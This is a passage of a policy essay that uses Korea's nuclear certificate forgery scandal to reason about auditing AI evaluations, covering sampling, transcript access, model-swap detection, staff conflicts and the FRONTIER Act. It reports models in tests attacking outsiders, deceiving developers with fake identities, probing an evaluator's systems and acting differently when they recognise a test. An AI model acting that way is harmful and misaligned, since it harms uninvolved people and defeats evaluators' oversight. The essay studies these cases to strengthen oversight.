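Comparing copies doesn't work when the tester falsified the original. Saehan TEP's copy would have matched KHNP's. To find this kind of forgery, investigators have to go back to the instrument readings or to the laboratory that took them, as they could with many equipment qualification reports. Visiting the tester also fails if it has closed down or thrown its records away.

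The foreign documents came from 3,264 issuers in 60 countries, about 85 documents per issuer, so investigators confirmed them by e-mail or letter. A letter can establish that an issuer recognises a document if it reaches the real issuer. A checker who copies the address from a forged certificate may be writing to the forger. A busy clerk may also confirm the number and date without comparing every page, and so miss an altered reading.

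Investigators found that about one in 400 foreign documents was false or unverifiable, compared with about one in 76 Korean documents. Foreign testers may have been more honest, or their Korean customers may have found them harder to influence. But a letter is a weaker check than a visit, so the difference in method could also explain part of the gap.

The government also wanted someone from outside the Korean industry to review the certificates. Finlayson (2013), in *South Korea Selects Lloyd's Register to Review Possible Forged Nuclear Certificates*, reports that the government chose Lloyd's Register, a British company best known for certifying ships, for a two-year review starting that October. Its reviewers presumably had no family ties to KEPCO E&C and no stake in getting a reactor finished. However, they were to work with KHNP, whose own officials were among the accused, and the government,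 not Lloyd's Register, would report any forgeries to the regulator. Reviewing certificates also can't show whether the delivered cable matches the sample a laboratory tested.

A later rule requires testers to send their reports straight to KHNP. Before that, suppliers could submit the reports themselves, and so could alter or invent them. The rule costs almost nothing and would probably have stopped most of the 2012 forgeries, because KHNP would have expected certificates from the testers and not received them.

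Under the rule, Saehan TEP could still have sent its false report straight to KHNP. The rule would have exposed the report only if the Canadian laboratory, as a subcontractor, also had to send its results to KHNP. Someone at KHNP would still have had to act on those results, so the regulator should have received a copy too.

### How many documents to check

Investigators eventually went through hundreds of thousands of documents. A much smaller check would have been enough to show that something was wrong. If a share f of the documents is false and someone checks n of them at random, then

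chance of finding at least one = 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

About 0.77% of the Korean test documents were false, so a document picked at random has a 99.23% chance of being genuine. The chance that 100 such documents are all genuine is 0.9923¹⁰⁰, or about 46%, so a random sample of 100 has about a 54% chance of including at least one forgery.

| Share of false documents | 100 checks | 300 checks |
|---|---|---|
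| 0.77%, and each check recognises a forgery | 54% | 90% |
| 0.77%, but checks recognise only half of forgeries | 32% | 69% |
| 2.3%, as for qualification reports, and each check recognises a forgery | 90% | 99.9% |

Three hundred documents is about 0.1% of the Korean total. If forgeries were about as common in 2005 as they were later, KHNP could have learned of the problem seven years before the tip that exposed it.

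These figures depend on two assumptions. One is that forgeries are spread evenly through whatever the inspector samples. In a random draw from all 290,000 documents, it doesn't matter if a few suppliers wrote most of the forgeries. But an inspector is more likely to pick a supplier and read through its files. If one supplier in ten produced all the forgeries, an inspector who picks one supplier at random has at most a 10% chance of finding a forgery, even after reading every page of that supplier's files.

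The other assumption is that checking a false document always reveals that it is false. The middle row of the table shows the effect of missing half of the false documents. Asking Saehan TEP to confirm its own reports would never catch its forgery, however many documents were checked.

Sampling is also much better at discovering that forgery exists than at catching a particular forger. If a supplier had a single false document, the chance that it would be among the 300 sampled would be about one in a thousand. Under the 2014 law, the surcharge deters a supplier with a large profit only if the chance of detection is above one in three. To reach that chance for a supplier with seven forged certificates, close to the average in the 2012 case, KHNP would have had to check about 6% of all documents. In practice it might have needed to check fewer, because finding one forgery would lead inspectors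 to the supplier's other papers.

It makes more sense to check every one of the few documents on which a reactor's safety depends. Investigators counted 3,432 equipment qualification reports, Korean and foreign. Checking them all is a lot of work, but much less than replacing cable in finished reactors.

### Reports, transcripts and repeat tests in AI

When a developer summarises an outside evaluation in its system card, readers get the result from the supplier. They can get it directly from the evaluator if the evaluator publishes a signed report on its own website, which is the closest AI has to the direct-submission rule. The UK AI Security Institute did this in September 2026 with *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations*. It had tested OpenAI's model before release and found that the model attacked outsiders more often than two earlier OpenAI models did,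 sometimes using fake identities to deceive software developers. Readers can compare this report with whatever OpenAI writes about the same test.

A signed report shows who issued the result, but the evaluator could still have misreported it. Checking for this requires the raw transcripts, which record everything the model wrote, the commands it ran and the replies it received. They are equivalent to the log from the steam chamber.

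Transcripts also show how a model got its score. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes models trying to cheat in tests of their abilities, and treats the number of detected attempts as a lower bound. In one case, a cybersecurity test was impossible to solve because it had been set up wrongly. The model ran code on an outside service to try to get into the institute's evaluation systems. The score alone would have shown only a failed test, not this attempt.

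An incident in July 2026 led to an unusually thorough exchange of transcripts. The institute was testing Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, on a cybersecurity exercise with live internet access. The model submitted malicious code to a real, unrelated software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model's unsanctioned actions affected real people or organisations in nine of 43 runs.

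Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) explain in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* that a few researchers at the institute and at Anthropic could read the unredacted transcripts, while a larger group saw redacted ones. Because both organisations had readers and published their own analyses, neither could easily misreport what the model had done. However, the two teams discussed their findings as they worked, so their agreement is weaker evidence than if they had worked separately. The institute was also giving METR the transcripts for a separate review.

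An auditor can check only the transcripts it receives. After other incidents, Anthropic searched roughly 141,000 transcripts and found three cases in which its models had broken into real systems. It missed a set of transcripts, which its staff noticed only in August while assembling material for METR. That set contained a fourth case, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). The company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. The omission was accidental, but a company that wanted to hide an incident could leave out the same files on purpose, so an auditor should be able to draw its own sample from the complete records.

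Transcripts also can't show what a model would have done if the evaluator had tried harder. To find out, a second team has to repeat the test, much as the engineering colleges did with pollution readings in Gujarat. It should first use the original prompts, tools and number of attempts, because otherwise a different result wouldn't show whether the first team was wrong. Once it has reproduced the result, it can change the method and see whether the conclusion holds.

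### Whether the tested model is the deployed one

As with cable, the product in use may differ from the one tested. The developer may release a later version than the evaluator saw. It may also keep the same model but give it a new tool or relax a filter, so that the old test results no longer apply to what people are using. Brundage and colleagues call this second problem configuration drift. They also warn that an audit may cover a company's best-behaved product while a riskier one runs elsewhere, perhaps only inside the company.

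Evaluators sometimes choose to test a version of a model that differs from the public one. The UK institute switched off Mythos 5's cyber safeguards to see what the model would attempt if nothing blocked it. The result describes something close to a worst case, and readers need to know that before applying it to the public product.

Research on detecting swapped models has mostly studied services that advertise one model and might secretly answer with a cheaper one. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) tried a statistical test on three major public services. In *API-TAIL* (2026), the auditor sends prompts to the service and keeps the replies. The auditor then runs the advertised model on its own computers and calculates how likely that model would have been to produce each successive piece of the text. Too many unlikely pieces suggest that another model wrote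 the replies.

The hardest case is a provider that only sometimes swaps the model. If it sends 5% of requests to a cheaper model, 100 requests have a 99.4% chance of including at least one substitute. But the auditor still has to recognise a few substituted replies among about 95 genuine ones, so the assumption about recognition matters more here than the number of checks.

Existing tests can also raise false alarms. *CertClaim* (2026) notes that they can flag a different model when an honest provider has only changed its hidden instructions or the setting that controls how random the replies are.

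*API-TAIL*'s method needs the model's weights, which leading developers keep secret. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) says that many other techniques also assume access that outsiders don't have. An auditor working with the developer's consent is in a better position. Brundage and colleagues suggest that it record a statistical signature of the model during the audit and later check whether the deployed model has the same one.

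### The four AI Assurance Levels

Audits differ so much in what they can rule out that Brundage and colleagues propose labeling each one with an AI Assurance Level (AAL). At higher levels, the auditor sees more and takes less on trust.

| Level | What the auditor sees | What it can still miss | Estimated readiness, as of January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Several versions of one system, through an interface with filters on or off, plus some internal documents, over weeks | Abilities that take skill to bring out, undisclosed models, any deliberate concealment | Already possible |
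| AAL-2, moderate | Some of the inner workings of key systems, samples of training and test logs, records of computing use and past incidents, and staff, over months | Problems in areas it didn't sample, long-running concealment, sophisticated fraud | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3, high | All models, training data, safety decisions and related internal messages, over years | Tampered monitoring, collusion between several parties | Possibly early 2027 |
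| AAL-4, very high | All of the above, plus tamper-evident logs, checks of the hardware and surprise inspections | Entirely new ways of cheating | Possibly late 2027 |

At AAL-1, an auditor might conclude that three weeks of testing produced no evidence that a system could reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. The auditor would largely rely on the company's word about how the system was built and which other systems exist. An auditor at AAL-2 repeats a sample of the company's own tests and confirms that the audited model is the deployed one. It should then notice if the company reported only favourable results, but it still assumes that nobody is deliberately deceiving it.

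The two highest levels mostly do without that assumption. At AAL-3, the auditor may examine anything that concerns it, and a certificate lapses automatically if the company changes something important. AAL-4 borrows from how arms control treaties are verified and is meant to work even against a well-funded company that intends to cheat.

The levels mainly measure how well an auditor could catch a dishonest company, but in the cable case the tester was dishonest too. More access would not have helped, because Saehan TEP already had the correct result. AAL-3 partly addresses this by using several auditors and an oversight body that receives the full reports and can inspect the audit, but it still depends on at least one auditor being honest and competent. At AAL-4, the teams have no shared dependencies, so corrupting one would not corrupt the others.

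In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues considered AAL-1 the highest level reached in practice. METR's risk report of early 2026 and the two analyses of the unredacted Mythos 5 transcripts have since gone further, with features of AAL-2. But the companies in METR's report could withdraw, and the transcripts concerned a single incident. AAL-3 would require years of access and the authority to look anywhere, and no arrangement described so far comes close to that.

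An AAL-1 audit would cost an estimated $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and audits at higher levels several million dollars a year. Brundage and colleagues call these estimates very uncertain.

### Few reports but no agreed pass mark

It helps that there are fewer AI reports to check than there were Korean certificates. The ICML paper on funding found only about two outside evaluations per system card, so a second team could examine every important one instead of a random sample. If six leading developers each had one AAL-2 audit a year, the total cost might be $6 million or somewhat more, which is less than Koivula and Tlaie's proposed fund would collect from a single developer. Finding enough qualified people would probably be harder than finding the money.

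It is less clear what a second team should count as a pass. A control cable's insulation resistance must exceed one megohm, a figure everyone knows before the test begins. No such figure exists for most kinds of dangerous AI behaviour. Järviniemi and colleagues put eight models through 100 simulated cybersecurity exercises and measured how often each tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise. Mythos 5 did so in 60% of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32%, Opus 4.8 in 8%, GPT-5.6 Sol in 7%, Opus 5 in 1% and Mythos 5.1 in 0.3%. Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 never did.

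A score of 60% is unacceptable, but no standard establishes whether 1% is acceptable in scenarios that researchers designed to tempt the model. A score of zero can also be less reassuring than it looks. When GPT-5.5 stopped short of an attack, the main reason it wrote down was that the attack would be impractical, while Opus 5.5 mostly reasoned that it would be harmful or outside the task. GPT-5.5 might therefore behave worse where attacking is easier.

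The choice of method can matter more than the pass mark. Järviniemi and colleagues recreated the July incident in a simulation, starting from the model's summary of its work so far. They added as many as 16 pieces of evidence that the software maintainer was a real person who was not part of the exercise. Then they either let the model continue or asked it directly about the situation.

With about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would be harmful and out of scope. But when it continued the task, it attacked in every sample, even with all 16 additions. When the researchers added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in three of 25 samples. An evaluator that only asked the model questions could have issued an honest report, and a second team could have confirmed it, but both would have been badly wrong about how the model behaves.

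### Models that recognise a test

Unlike a cable in a steam chamber that simulates an accident, an AI model can sometimes tell an evaluation from ordinary use, and may behave differently as a result. This could distort a result in either direction. If a model thinks it is in a simulation, it may attack because nobody would get hurt, and the test will exaggerate the danger. If it thinks somebody is testing its conduct, it may behave unusually well.

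The UK institute encountered both problems in its 100 exercises. GPT-6 Astra correctly stated in its reasoning in 89% of runs that its tools' replies were fabricated. Its 32% attack rate is therefore hard to interpret, and the researchers left it out of their reconstruction of the July incident. Anthropic's newer models attacked much less than Mythos 5, but they were also much more likely to suspect a test of their alignment, meaning whether they pursue the goals people intend. Mythos 5 raised that possibility in only 2% of runs. The institute could not tell how much of the improvement came from better alignment and how much from recognising the test.

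Evaluators can try to make tests more realistic. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, imitated the tools and messages of a real coding assistant. On ordinary tasks, the best model distinguished the imitation from the institute's own everyday use 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. But the tests that mattered gave models an opportunity to sabotage safety research. Models still found those more test-like than ordinary use, so the realistic setting didn't fully disguise the unusual requests.

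In the same study, Sonnet 4.5 mentioned being tested in 36.3% of cases when it could reason first, and a preview of Opus 4.5 did so in 17.1%. These figures probably understate how often models recognise tests, because a model may recognise one without mentioning it. *The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic research that looked for signs of recognition in a model's internal activity. The research found them in about 26% of problems from a well-known programming test, compared with under 1% of real conversations.

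Vishwarupe and colleagues define the evaluation differential as the rate of a behaviour in tests minus its rate in use, so

rate in use = rate in tests − evaluation differential

Suppose the safety limit for scheming is 10% of runs and a model schemes in 5% of its test runs, so it appears to pass. If recognising the test lowers its rate of scheming by 20 percentage points (a differential of −20), the model schemes in 25% of runs in real use. More tests of the same kind would only measure the 5% more precisely. Pooling test runs with real use would not help, because a model that always behaves well in tests and never in use can have the same average as one that behaves well half the time in both.

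The two rates have to be measured separately. Hsu and Arnesen (2026) at OpenAI did this for six models in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*. All six did worse in safety tests than in comparable real use, the opposite of what one would expect if models behaved better when tested. Telling a model only that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it what the evaluation was for changed the results a lot. A wrong description of the purpose moved the results in the opposite direction from a correct one.

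A small experiment on Anthropic's Fable 5.2 seems to conflict with this. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) told the model in one added line that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, and the share of runs in which it took a forbidden shortcut fell from 34% to 7%. For the earlier Fable 5.1, the share fell only from 57% to 53%. The work took only a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative. The added line also gave a hint of what the benchmark measured, so the result may still fit Hsu and Arnesen's finding.

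Bad results therefore deserve more weight than good ones. In the July incident, Mythos 5 described real people as simulated and attacked them, so a model's belief that nothing is real is a poor reason to dismiss what it does in a test. The UK institute recommends treating such behaviour as important evidence of misalignment. A good result from a model that suspected a test is much weaker evidence, and evaluators should publish how often the model suspected one beside the score. They would need records of real use to find out how the model behaves when it doesn't suspect a test, and the developers of the leading models hold most of those records.

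## Movement of staff between assessors and the companies they assess

Many of the people best able to interpret developers' records learned how while working for developers. An evaluator that wants their skill has to hire them, and they may still have ties to the company they left. Some evaluators' staff also leave to work for developers.

### Four kinds of tie

An engineer reviewing a former colleague's report may read it less closely because they remember that colleague as careful. But former employees can also be severe critics who know where to look for problems. Park Jong-woon, who worked on reactors at KEPCO and KHNP until the early 2000s, told MIT Technology Review that KHNP had kept only 10% to 20% of the safety features it first added to its main reactor design after Chernobyl.

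An assessor who hopes to move to a job at the company they are assessing has a reason to be lenient before any connection between them is visible. By the time the move becomes public, the assessment may be a year old.

Ownership creates a more direct incentive. A reviewer who owns part of a testing laboratory loses money if it loses clients, so the reviewer has a financial reason to accept its reports even without a bribe. The incentive is slightly less direct if the owner is the reviewer's husband or sister.

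Friendship and shared training are the hardest ties to regulate. Kim Min-kyu, the Hyosung sales manager who was fired after reporting corruption, said a KHNP procurement manager once phoned him about a clumsy forgery in a bidding document and told him to redo it properly. Kim didn't mention a payment or a job offer. The two sides may have just got used to working this way.

### Saehan TEP's owners and KHNP's instruction

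Some employees of KEPCO E&C, which reviewed Saehan TEP's reports, had a stake in Saehan TEP's success because they or their relatives were among its officials and investors. It is unclear how large these stakes were, or whether the engineers who passed the cable report held any.

Nuclear Monitor's *Nuclear corruption and the partial reform of South Korea's nuclear mafia* (2020) quotes a fuller account of the forgery by the energy scholar Philip Andrews-Speed. The Canadian laboratory, RCM Technologies, tested six samples, and one passed. JS Cable sent six more, and two passed, but those two had not received the required radiation before testing. This matches the regulator's statement that nine of 12 tests failed. KHNP then told KEPCO E&C to make the results acceptable, and KEPCO E&C, Saehan TEP and JS Cable agreed to change the reports.

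If this is right, KEPCO E&C both overlooked the forgery and took part in it. The ties to Saehan TEP may have made that agreement easier to reach and to keep secret. But KHNP could have given the same instruction even if no KEPCO E&C employee had owned shares, and Andrews-Speed writes that KHNP has undue influence over KEPCO E&C. Banning the ties would have removed one motive but not the pressure from KHNP.

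### Korea's three-year employment ban

The 2014 law that introduced the surcharge for forgers, the *Act on the Control and Supervision on Nuclear Power Suppliers, Etc*, also tried to break these ties. Executives and certain other employees of the state nuclear companies must register their property. For three years after they retire, they may not work for an institution closely related to the business of their old department or company. A supplier that hires one of them anyway risks the same surcharge as one that forges a certificate.

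The act also forbids all employees of these companies to invest in a private company closely related to their duties. The ban extends to their spouses and direct ancestors and descendants, the relatives listed in Korea's general ethics law for officials.

This investment ban would have dealt with much of the Saehan TEP problem. It would have barred a KEPCO E&C engineer who reviewed a laboratory's cable reports from owning part of that laboratory. The ban would also have covered the engineer's wife and father, but apparently not a brother. The employment ban would have done less, because it doesn't cover reviewers too junior to have to register their property, or people who leave a laboratory to join the company that reviews its work.

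Much also depends on what counts as "closely related", which a government ethics committee decides for civil servants. The committee considers the division where a person worked in the five years before retirement, or the whole ministry if the person was senior, according to the Ministry of Personnel Management's *Employment Restrictions for Retired Civil Servants*.

The civic group People's Solidarity for Participatory Democracy examined what the committee did with 81 requests from retirees of KEPCO, KHNP and KEPCO E&C between January 2016 and May 2021. According to Song (2021), in *KEPCO and Subsidiary Retirees Reemployed Like Mutual Aid*, the decisions were as follows:

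| Decision | Requests |
|---|---|
| Allowed, no close relation to the old job | 42 |
| Allowed as an exception, despite a relation | 28 |
| Refused | 11 |

If all 11 refusals involved related work, the committee allowed 28 of the 39 moves in which it found a relation, or 72%. Seven of the approved moves were to companies or institutions that had, or were about to sign, contracts with KHNP or KEPCO E&C. The civic group considered five of the committee's decisions inappropriate.

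Another 18 retirees took jobs without asking the committee first. It later reviewed their cases and ruled against half of them, compared with about one in seven of those who had asked. This may be because people who expected a refusal were more likely to skip the review, though the numbers are small.

These figures leave out retirees who never applied for a job because of the ban, and deterring them may be its main effect. The committee does sometimes block senior officials. In August 2026 it blocked 20 of 94 moves by retired officials from across the government, including one by a former energy vice minister who wanted to advise Samsung Global Research, according to Financial News' *Police retirees blocked from moving to major companies and law firms* (2026). Asia Economy's *Stricter Employment Restrictions for Retired Public Officials* describes others who wait out the three years as part-time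 advisers to small companies.

The ban also doesn't stop a company from rehiring its own former staff. Three senior KEPCO E&C officials resigned over the parts scandal, and the company took one back within two months and the other two within nine, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Nuclear fraud figures back on job* (2014). They returned as contract workers on 50 to 60 million won a year, down from as much as 180 million. One had been acting chief executive for four months. The newspaper doesn't report that any of them took part in the forgery, and they may have resigned mainly to calm the public. But an engineer at the company could reasonably have concluded that its senior people looked after one another.

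In June 2020, Korea's anti-corruption commission recommended that KEPCO, KHNP and 16 other energy institutions award no direct contracts for two years to a company that had one of their retirees as an executive (Moon, *KEPCO, KHNP Retirees' Employment Companies Banned from Private Contracts for 2 Years*). This is a sensible idea, because retirees could still use their skills but couldn't bring in direct contracts from their former employer. It would not have affected Saehan TEP's work on the cable, though, because JS Cable was the client.

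Andrews-Speed thinks the reforms solved only part of the problem. In this view, the government and the two monopolists, KHNP and KEPCO E&C, are still the core of Korea's "nuclear mafia", and ministries still have too much influence over both companies. After 2013 the government lowered the rank of the regulator's chair from minister to vice minister, which Andrews-Speed thinks had more to do with civil servants' career mobility than with nuclear safety.

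### The inspectors who went to KPMG

An American case shows in more detail how the movement of staff can corrupt oversight. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) inspects the work of firms that audit listed companies. It found deficiencies in nearly half of the KPMG audits it inspected in 2013. KPMG then recruited one of the board's supervisors, Brian Sweet.

Before leaving the PCAOB, Sweet downloaded confidential inspection material, according to the US Securities and Exchange Commission's announcement *Six Accountants Charged with Using Leaked Confidential PCAOB Data* (2018). At KPMG, he told his new supervisors which clients' audits the board planned to inspect that year. Cynthia Holder, who was still an inspector at the board, gave Sweet access to more material and then joined KPMG herself. Jeffrey Wada, another PCAOB employee, then leaked inspection plans to Holder while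 he was looking for a job at KPMG.

KPMG staff used the lists to go back over their audits of at least seven banks. They revised working papers after the firm had issued its audit reports, so that inspectors would find fewer problems. Even inspectors who did their work honestly could therefore have been misled about the quality of KPMG's audits. The scheme ran from 2015 until February 2017.

KPMG admitted the facts and paid a penalty, which also covered cheating by its auditors on internal training exams, according to the SEC's *KPMG Paying $50 Million Penalty for Illicit Use of PCAOB Data* (2019). The individuals' criminal convictions were later vacated. Bloomberg Government's *KPMG Inspection Cheating Case Wraps But Painful Lessons Linger* reports that Holder's was the last. An appeals court had ruled in an unrelated case that advance knowledge of an agency's regulatory plans was not government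 property, and prosecutors then conceded that they had not proved the PCAOB's information was property either, as the law firm King & Spalding explains. The courts had changed their view of what the fraud law covered, but KPMG's admission still stands.

A one-year cooling-off period would have made Sweet's list nearly useless, because most of the inspections would have been over by the time he arrived. It would not have stopped the leaks from Wada, who still worked at the board, or from Holder before she moved. To prevent leaks like theirs, the board would have had to limit who could see the plans, and require staff to report talks about a job with a firm and stop working on that firm.

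### What research on job moves has found

Researchers have looked in company accounts for evidence of how often such moves do harm, which one scandal can't show. In 2004, Krishnagopal Menon and David Williams found that American companies with a former partner of their audit firm as an officer or director had larger abnormal accruals than companies without one. Abnormal accruals are the part of reported profit that rests on accounting estimates and that the company's business doesn't explain. The companies with a former partner were also more likely to only just meet analysts' forecasts. In 2005, Clive Lennox found that companies whose executives had come from their audit firm received clean audit opinions more often.

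But Marshall Geiger and colleagues, also in 2005, found little sign that finance executives hired from a company's auditor manipulated profits more than those hired from elsewhere. None of these researchers could assign executives to companies at random. A company planning aggressive accounting might seek out a former auditor, but so might a company that wants its accounts done properly.

Credit ratings offer a better comparison because several agencies rate the same company. Jess Cornaggia, Kimberly Cornaggia and Han Xia reported in 2016 that analysts who went to work for a company they had rated gave it more generous ratings shortly before leaving than other agencies did. We would expect this if the hope of a job makes assessors lenient.

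Lawyers at the SEC seem to behave differently. Ed deHaan and colleagues found in 2015 that those who later joined law firms defending companies had generally been tougher in enforcement cases. A law firm wants lawyers who can win, and a hard-fought case is good evidence of that. A company that hires the credit analyst who rated it may care more about whether the analyst treated it favorably.

Like a credit analyst, an AI evaluator could easily go on to work for a developer whose models they have tested, which may tempt them to be lenient. But developers also need people who can find dangerous behaviour before release, and a sharp, critical report would help an evaluator get such a job. It is hard to say which incentive is stronger.

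There is less evidence on cooling-off periods themselves. Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, an American audit firm may not audit a company if one of the company's top financial officers worked on its audit for the firm within the previous year. The act also created the PCAOB and made many other changes, so a simple comparison of audits before and after 2002 can't isolate the effect of this rule.

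### Moves between AI developers and evaluators

In AI, people have moved in both directions. Beth Barnes worked at OpenAI before founding the group that became METR. The UK AI Security Institute recruited Geoffrey Irving from Google DeepMind and Jade Leung from OpenAI for senior positions. Paul Christiano, who had led a safety team at OpenAI, was a trustee of the trust that helps choose Anthropic's board. He held that role until April 2024, when he became head of AI safety at the US government's institute, now CAISI.

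That institute's first director, Elizabeth Kelly, moved in the opposite direction, from assessor to company. In August 2024 the institute announced agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to test their models before release. Kelly left the government in February 2025 and joined Anthropic later that year. Tamay Besiroglu, who in January 2025 apologised for Epoch's handling of FrontierMath, left Epoch that spring to co-found Mechanize, which builds training environments for AI models.

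None of these moves is evidence that anyone softened a result. They also can't show how common such moves are, because people in prominent jobs are the easiest to trace. A proper count would record the earlier and later employers of everyone who had worked on outside evaluations, including the junior staff who run most of the tests. The ICML paper on evaluation funding contains a similar analysis of money, but there seems to be no equivalent for careers.

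Staff members' shares in a developer are harder to trace than their past jobs there. Former employees of a private company can usually sell their shares only when the company allows it, so someone who joins an evaluator may still own part of a developer years after leaving it. Readers of an evaluation usually can't tell whether any of its authors own such shares.

In May 2024 the news site Vox reported that departing OpenAI employees could lose equity they had already earned if they refused to sign a promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI then dropped the condition and released former employees from such promises. While the promises applied, a former employee who joined an evaluator could have lost money by publishing a critical report, even if the report had no effect on the share price.

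### An evaluator with three qualified people

The main argument for letting people move is that developers' staff learn skills that are hard to get elsewhere. Someone who has trained similar models is more likely to know how to bring out a dangerous ability. A former employee may also know which logs exist and which internal models to ask about. And if working for an evaluator meant never working for a developer again, fewer good researchers would do it.

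A ban as long as Korea's would leave AI auditors with outdated expertise. An AI researcher who spent three years away from the field would have missed several generations of models, whereas a cable-testing engineer would still know how to run a steam test after the same absence.

The argument for restriction is that an evaluator's report is of little use if its authors want the developer to do well, and both KEPCO E&C and the PCAOB had staff with such a motive. These arguments conflict most in a small organisation. Suppose an evaluator has three people who can test whether a model would help someone make a biological weapon. One of them left the developer last year and still holds $1 million of its shares, which she can't yet sell.

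If an assessor owns $1 million of shares in the developer she assesses, and a damaging report would reduce their value by 3%, she stands to lose $30,000. That is a conflict of interest, but a colleague without shares who hopes for a job at the developer could have much more at stake, and a register of shareholdings wouldn't show it.

Now suppose the model has a serious flaw, and each of the three has a 50% chance of finding it, independently of the others:

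| Arrangement | Chance that the report mentions the flaw |
|---|---|
| All three test and report honestly | 88% |
| The shareholder takes no part | 75% |
| The shareholder tests but hides anything she finds | 75% |
| All three test, but the shareholder edits the report and removes the flaw half the time | 44% |

Letting the shareholder test does no harm here, even if she is dishonest, as long as the other two testers can publish what they find without her approval. If she is honest, her testing raises the chance of reporting the flaw from 75% to 88%. The danger comes from letting her decide what goes into the report. The evaluator could mostly remove that danger by giving her no say over the final wording, whereas a total ban on shareholders would also lose her skill.

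This assumes that all three people look for the same flaw. A small team is more likely to divide the work, and then nobody else would notice what she left out. The team would also report that it had covered her part, whereas without her it would have had to admit a gap. One of the others should therefore repeat some of her tests, though the team may not have time for this. Whoever does so would also have to be willing to disagree with the person who knows the developer best.

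A cooling-off period wouldn't remove her financial interest, because she might still own the shares after three years. She should sell them as soon as she can, and until then the report should disclose them. Assigning her to assess a rival developer's model would help only partly, since a bad report on a competitor might raise the value of her shares.

An evaluator with thirty qualified people could leave her out of the test, but one with only three might have to cancel it under a strict ban. That would leave only the developer's own employees to run the test, and most of them probably hold shares as well.

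## Would the proposed rules for AI auditors have stopped the Korean fraud?

An evaluator can choose to keep a shareholding employee away from the final report, but lawmakers have begun to propose rules for auditors that wouldn't leave such safeguards up to them. The Korean cases suggest four problems to test these rules against: Saehan TEP altered a failing result, KEPCO E&C's reviewers accepted it, state-designated certifiers skipped tests, and some of KEPCO E&C's staff and their relatives were officials of or investors in the tester whose work the company reviewed.

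### The two audits in the FRONTIER Act

The most detailed rules are in the FRONTIER Act, a bill that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in the US House on 23 July 2026. It is not law. The House referred it to two committees the same day (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026), and no AI bill had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). On 19 November Trahan released a summary of an updated version and promised the full text later (Targeted News Service), so some details of the July text may change.

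The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would create two kinds of audit. A "large" frontier developer, with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development over three years, would have to hire a third party every year to check whether it had followed its own published safety framework. A "very large" developer, with revenue above $5 billion and spending of at least $10 billion, would also have to hire an independent verification organisation, a federally licensed private auditor. This auditor would judge whether the developer's framework and safeguards were adequate, and report at least every six months.

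The compliance audit alone would be of limited use, because a company can follow a weak framework perfectly. The verifier has the harder job of deciding whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. The bill defines that roughly as the risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of damage, in one incident. Two honest verifiers could easily disagree about whether the benefits outweigh the risk, and a verifier that wanted to please its client could overstate the benefits.

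A new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, would license the verifiers. Each applicant would have to show that it was independent of the AI industry and submit a plan listing its methods, its staff's qualifications and any subcontractors.

### An altered report

Under the bill, a verifier must send each report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, so the developer can't change it on the way. Korea's later direct-submission rule is similar, but only KHNP gets the report.

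The yearly compliance audit would follow the older route. The auditor would give its report to the developer, which would publish a redacted copy and send the same copy to the government. A developer that changed the report's wording would risk a fine of up to $1 million a day. The auditor could also notice the change on the developer's website, so the developer would need the auditor to stay silent.

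Neither route deals with a tester that falsifies its own report, as Saehan TEP did. But its subcontractor, the Canadian laboratory, had the true result, and the bill's rules on subcontractors are surprisingly close to what Korea needed. The verifier's plan must name its subcontractors, and each one takes on all the verifier's duties for its part of the work. Those duties probably include keeping the supporting records for five years, and the Under Secretary may ask for those records at any time. A Korean regulator with the same powers would have known that a Canadian laboratory ran the steam test, and could have asked for the original result.

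Under the proposed rules, somebody would still have had to ask the subcontractor for its original results. The verifier remains responsible for the final report, and it is unclear whether a subcontractor must also send its own results to the government. The Under Secretary could settle this with one sentence in the regulations.

The bill's penalties are weaker than they look. It forbids verifiers from knowingly misrepresenting anything important, but its fines apply to developers, not verifiers. A verifier that lied could lose its licence, and prosecutors could use the general federal law against false statements to the government, which carries up to five years in prison. Korea's surcharge for forgers has a similar gap for testing laboratories.

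The bill also protects verifiers from lawsuits over a catastrophe. The only exception is for death or serious injury, and victims would have to prove wilful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence. Some protection is arguably reasonable, because a small nonprofit could hardly insure itself against a billion-dollar loss and might otherwise refuse to do audits. But that doesn't justify sparing dishonest verifiers from fines.

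### A willing reviewer and a skipped test

KEPCO E&C's review did so much damage because everyone later in the process relied on it. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Under Secretary gets the auditor's report, state attorneys general can opt in to receive it, and the public sees a redacted version. Someone who wanted to suppress a problem would have to worry about readers in several governments.

The Under Secretary must review the safety incidents that developers report, but the July text doesn't require anyone to compare a verifier's report with the evidence behind it. An understaffed federal office could end up only recording that the reports had arrived, as KHNP did.

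Under the bill, the Under Secretary may order a licensed verifier to reproduce an earlier finding. Such a check would probably have exposed the cable fraud. But unlike the Gujarat experiment, the bill sets no minimum number of these checks. It also doesn't require a different verifier to carry them out.

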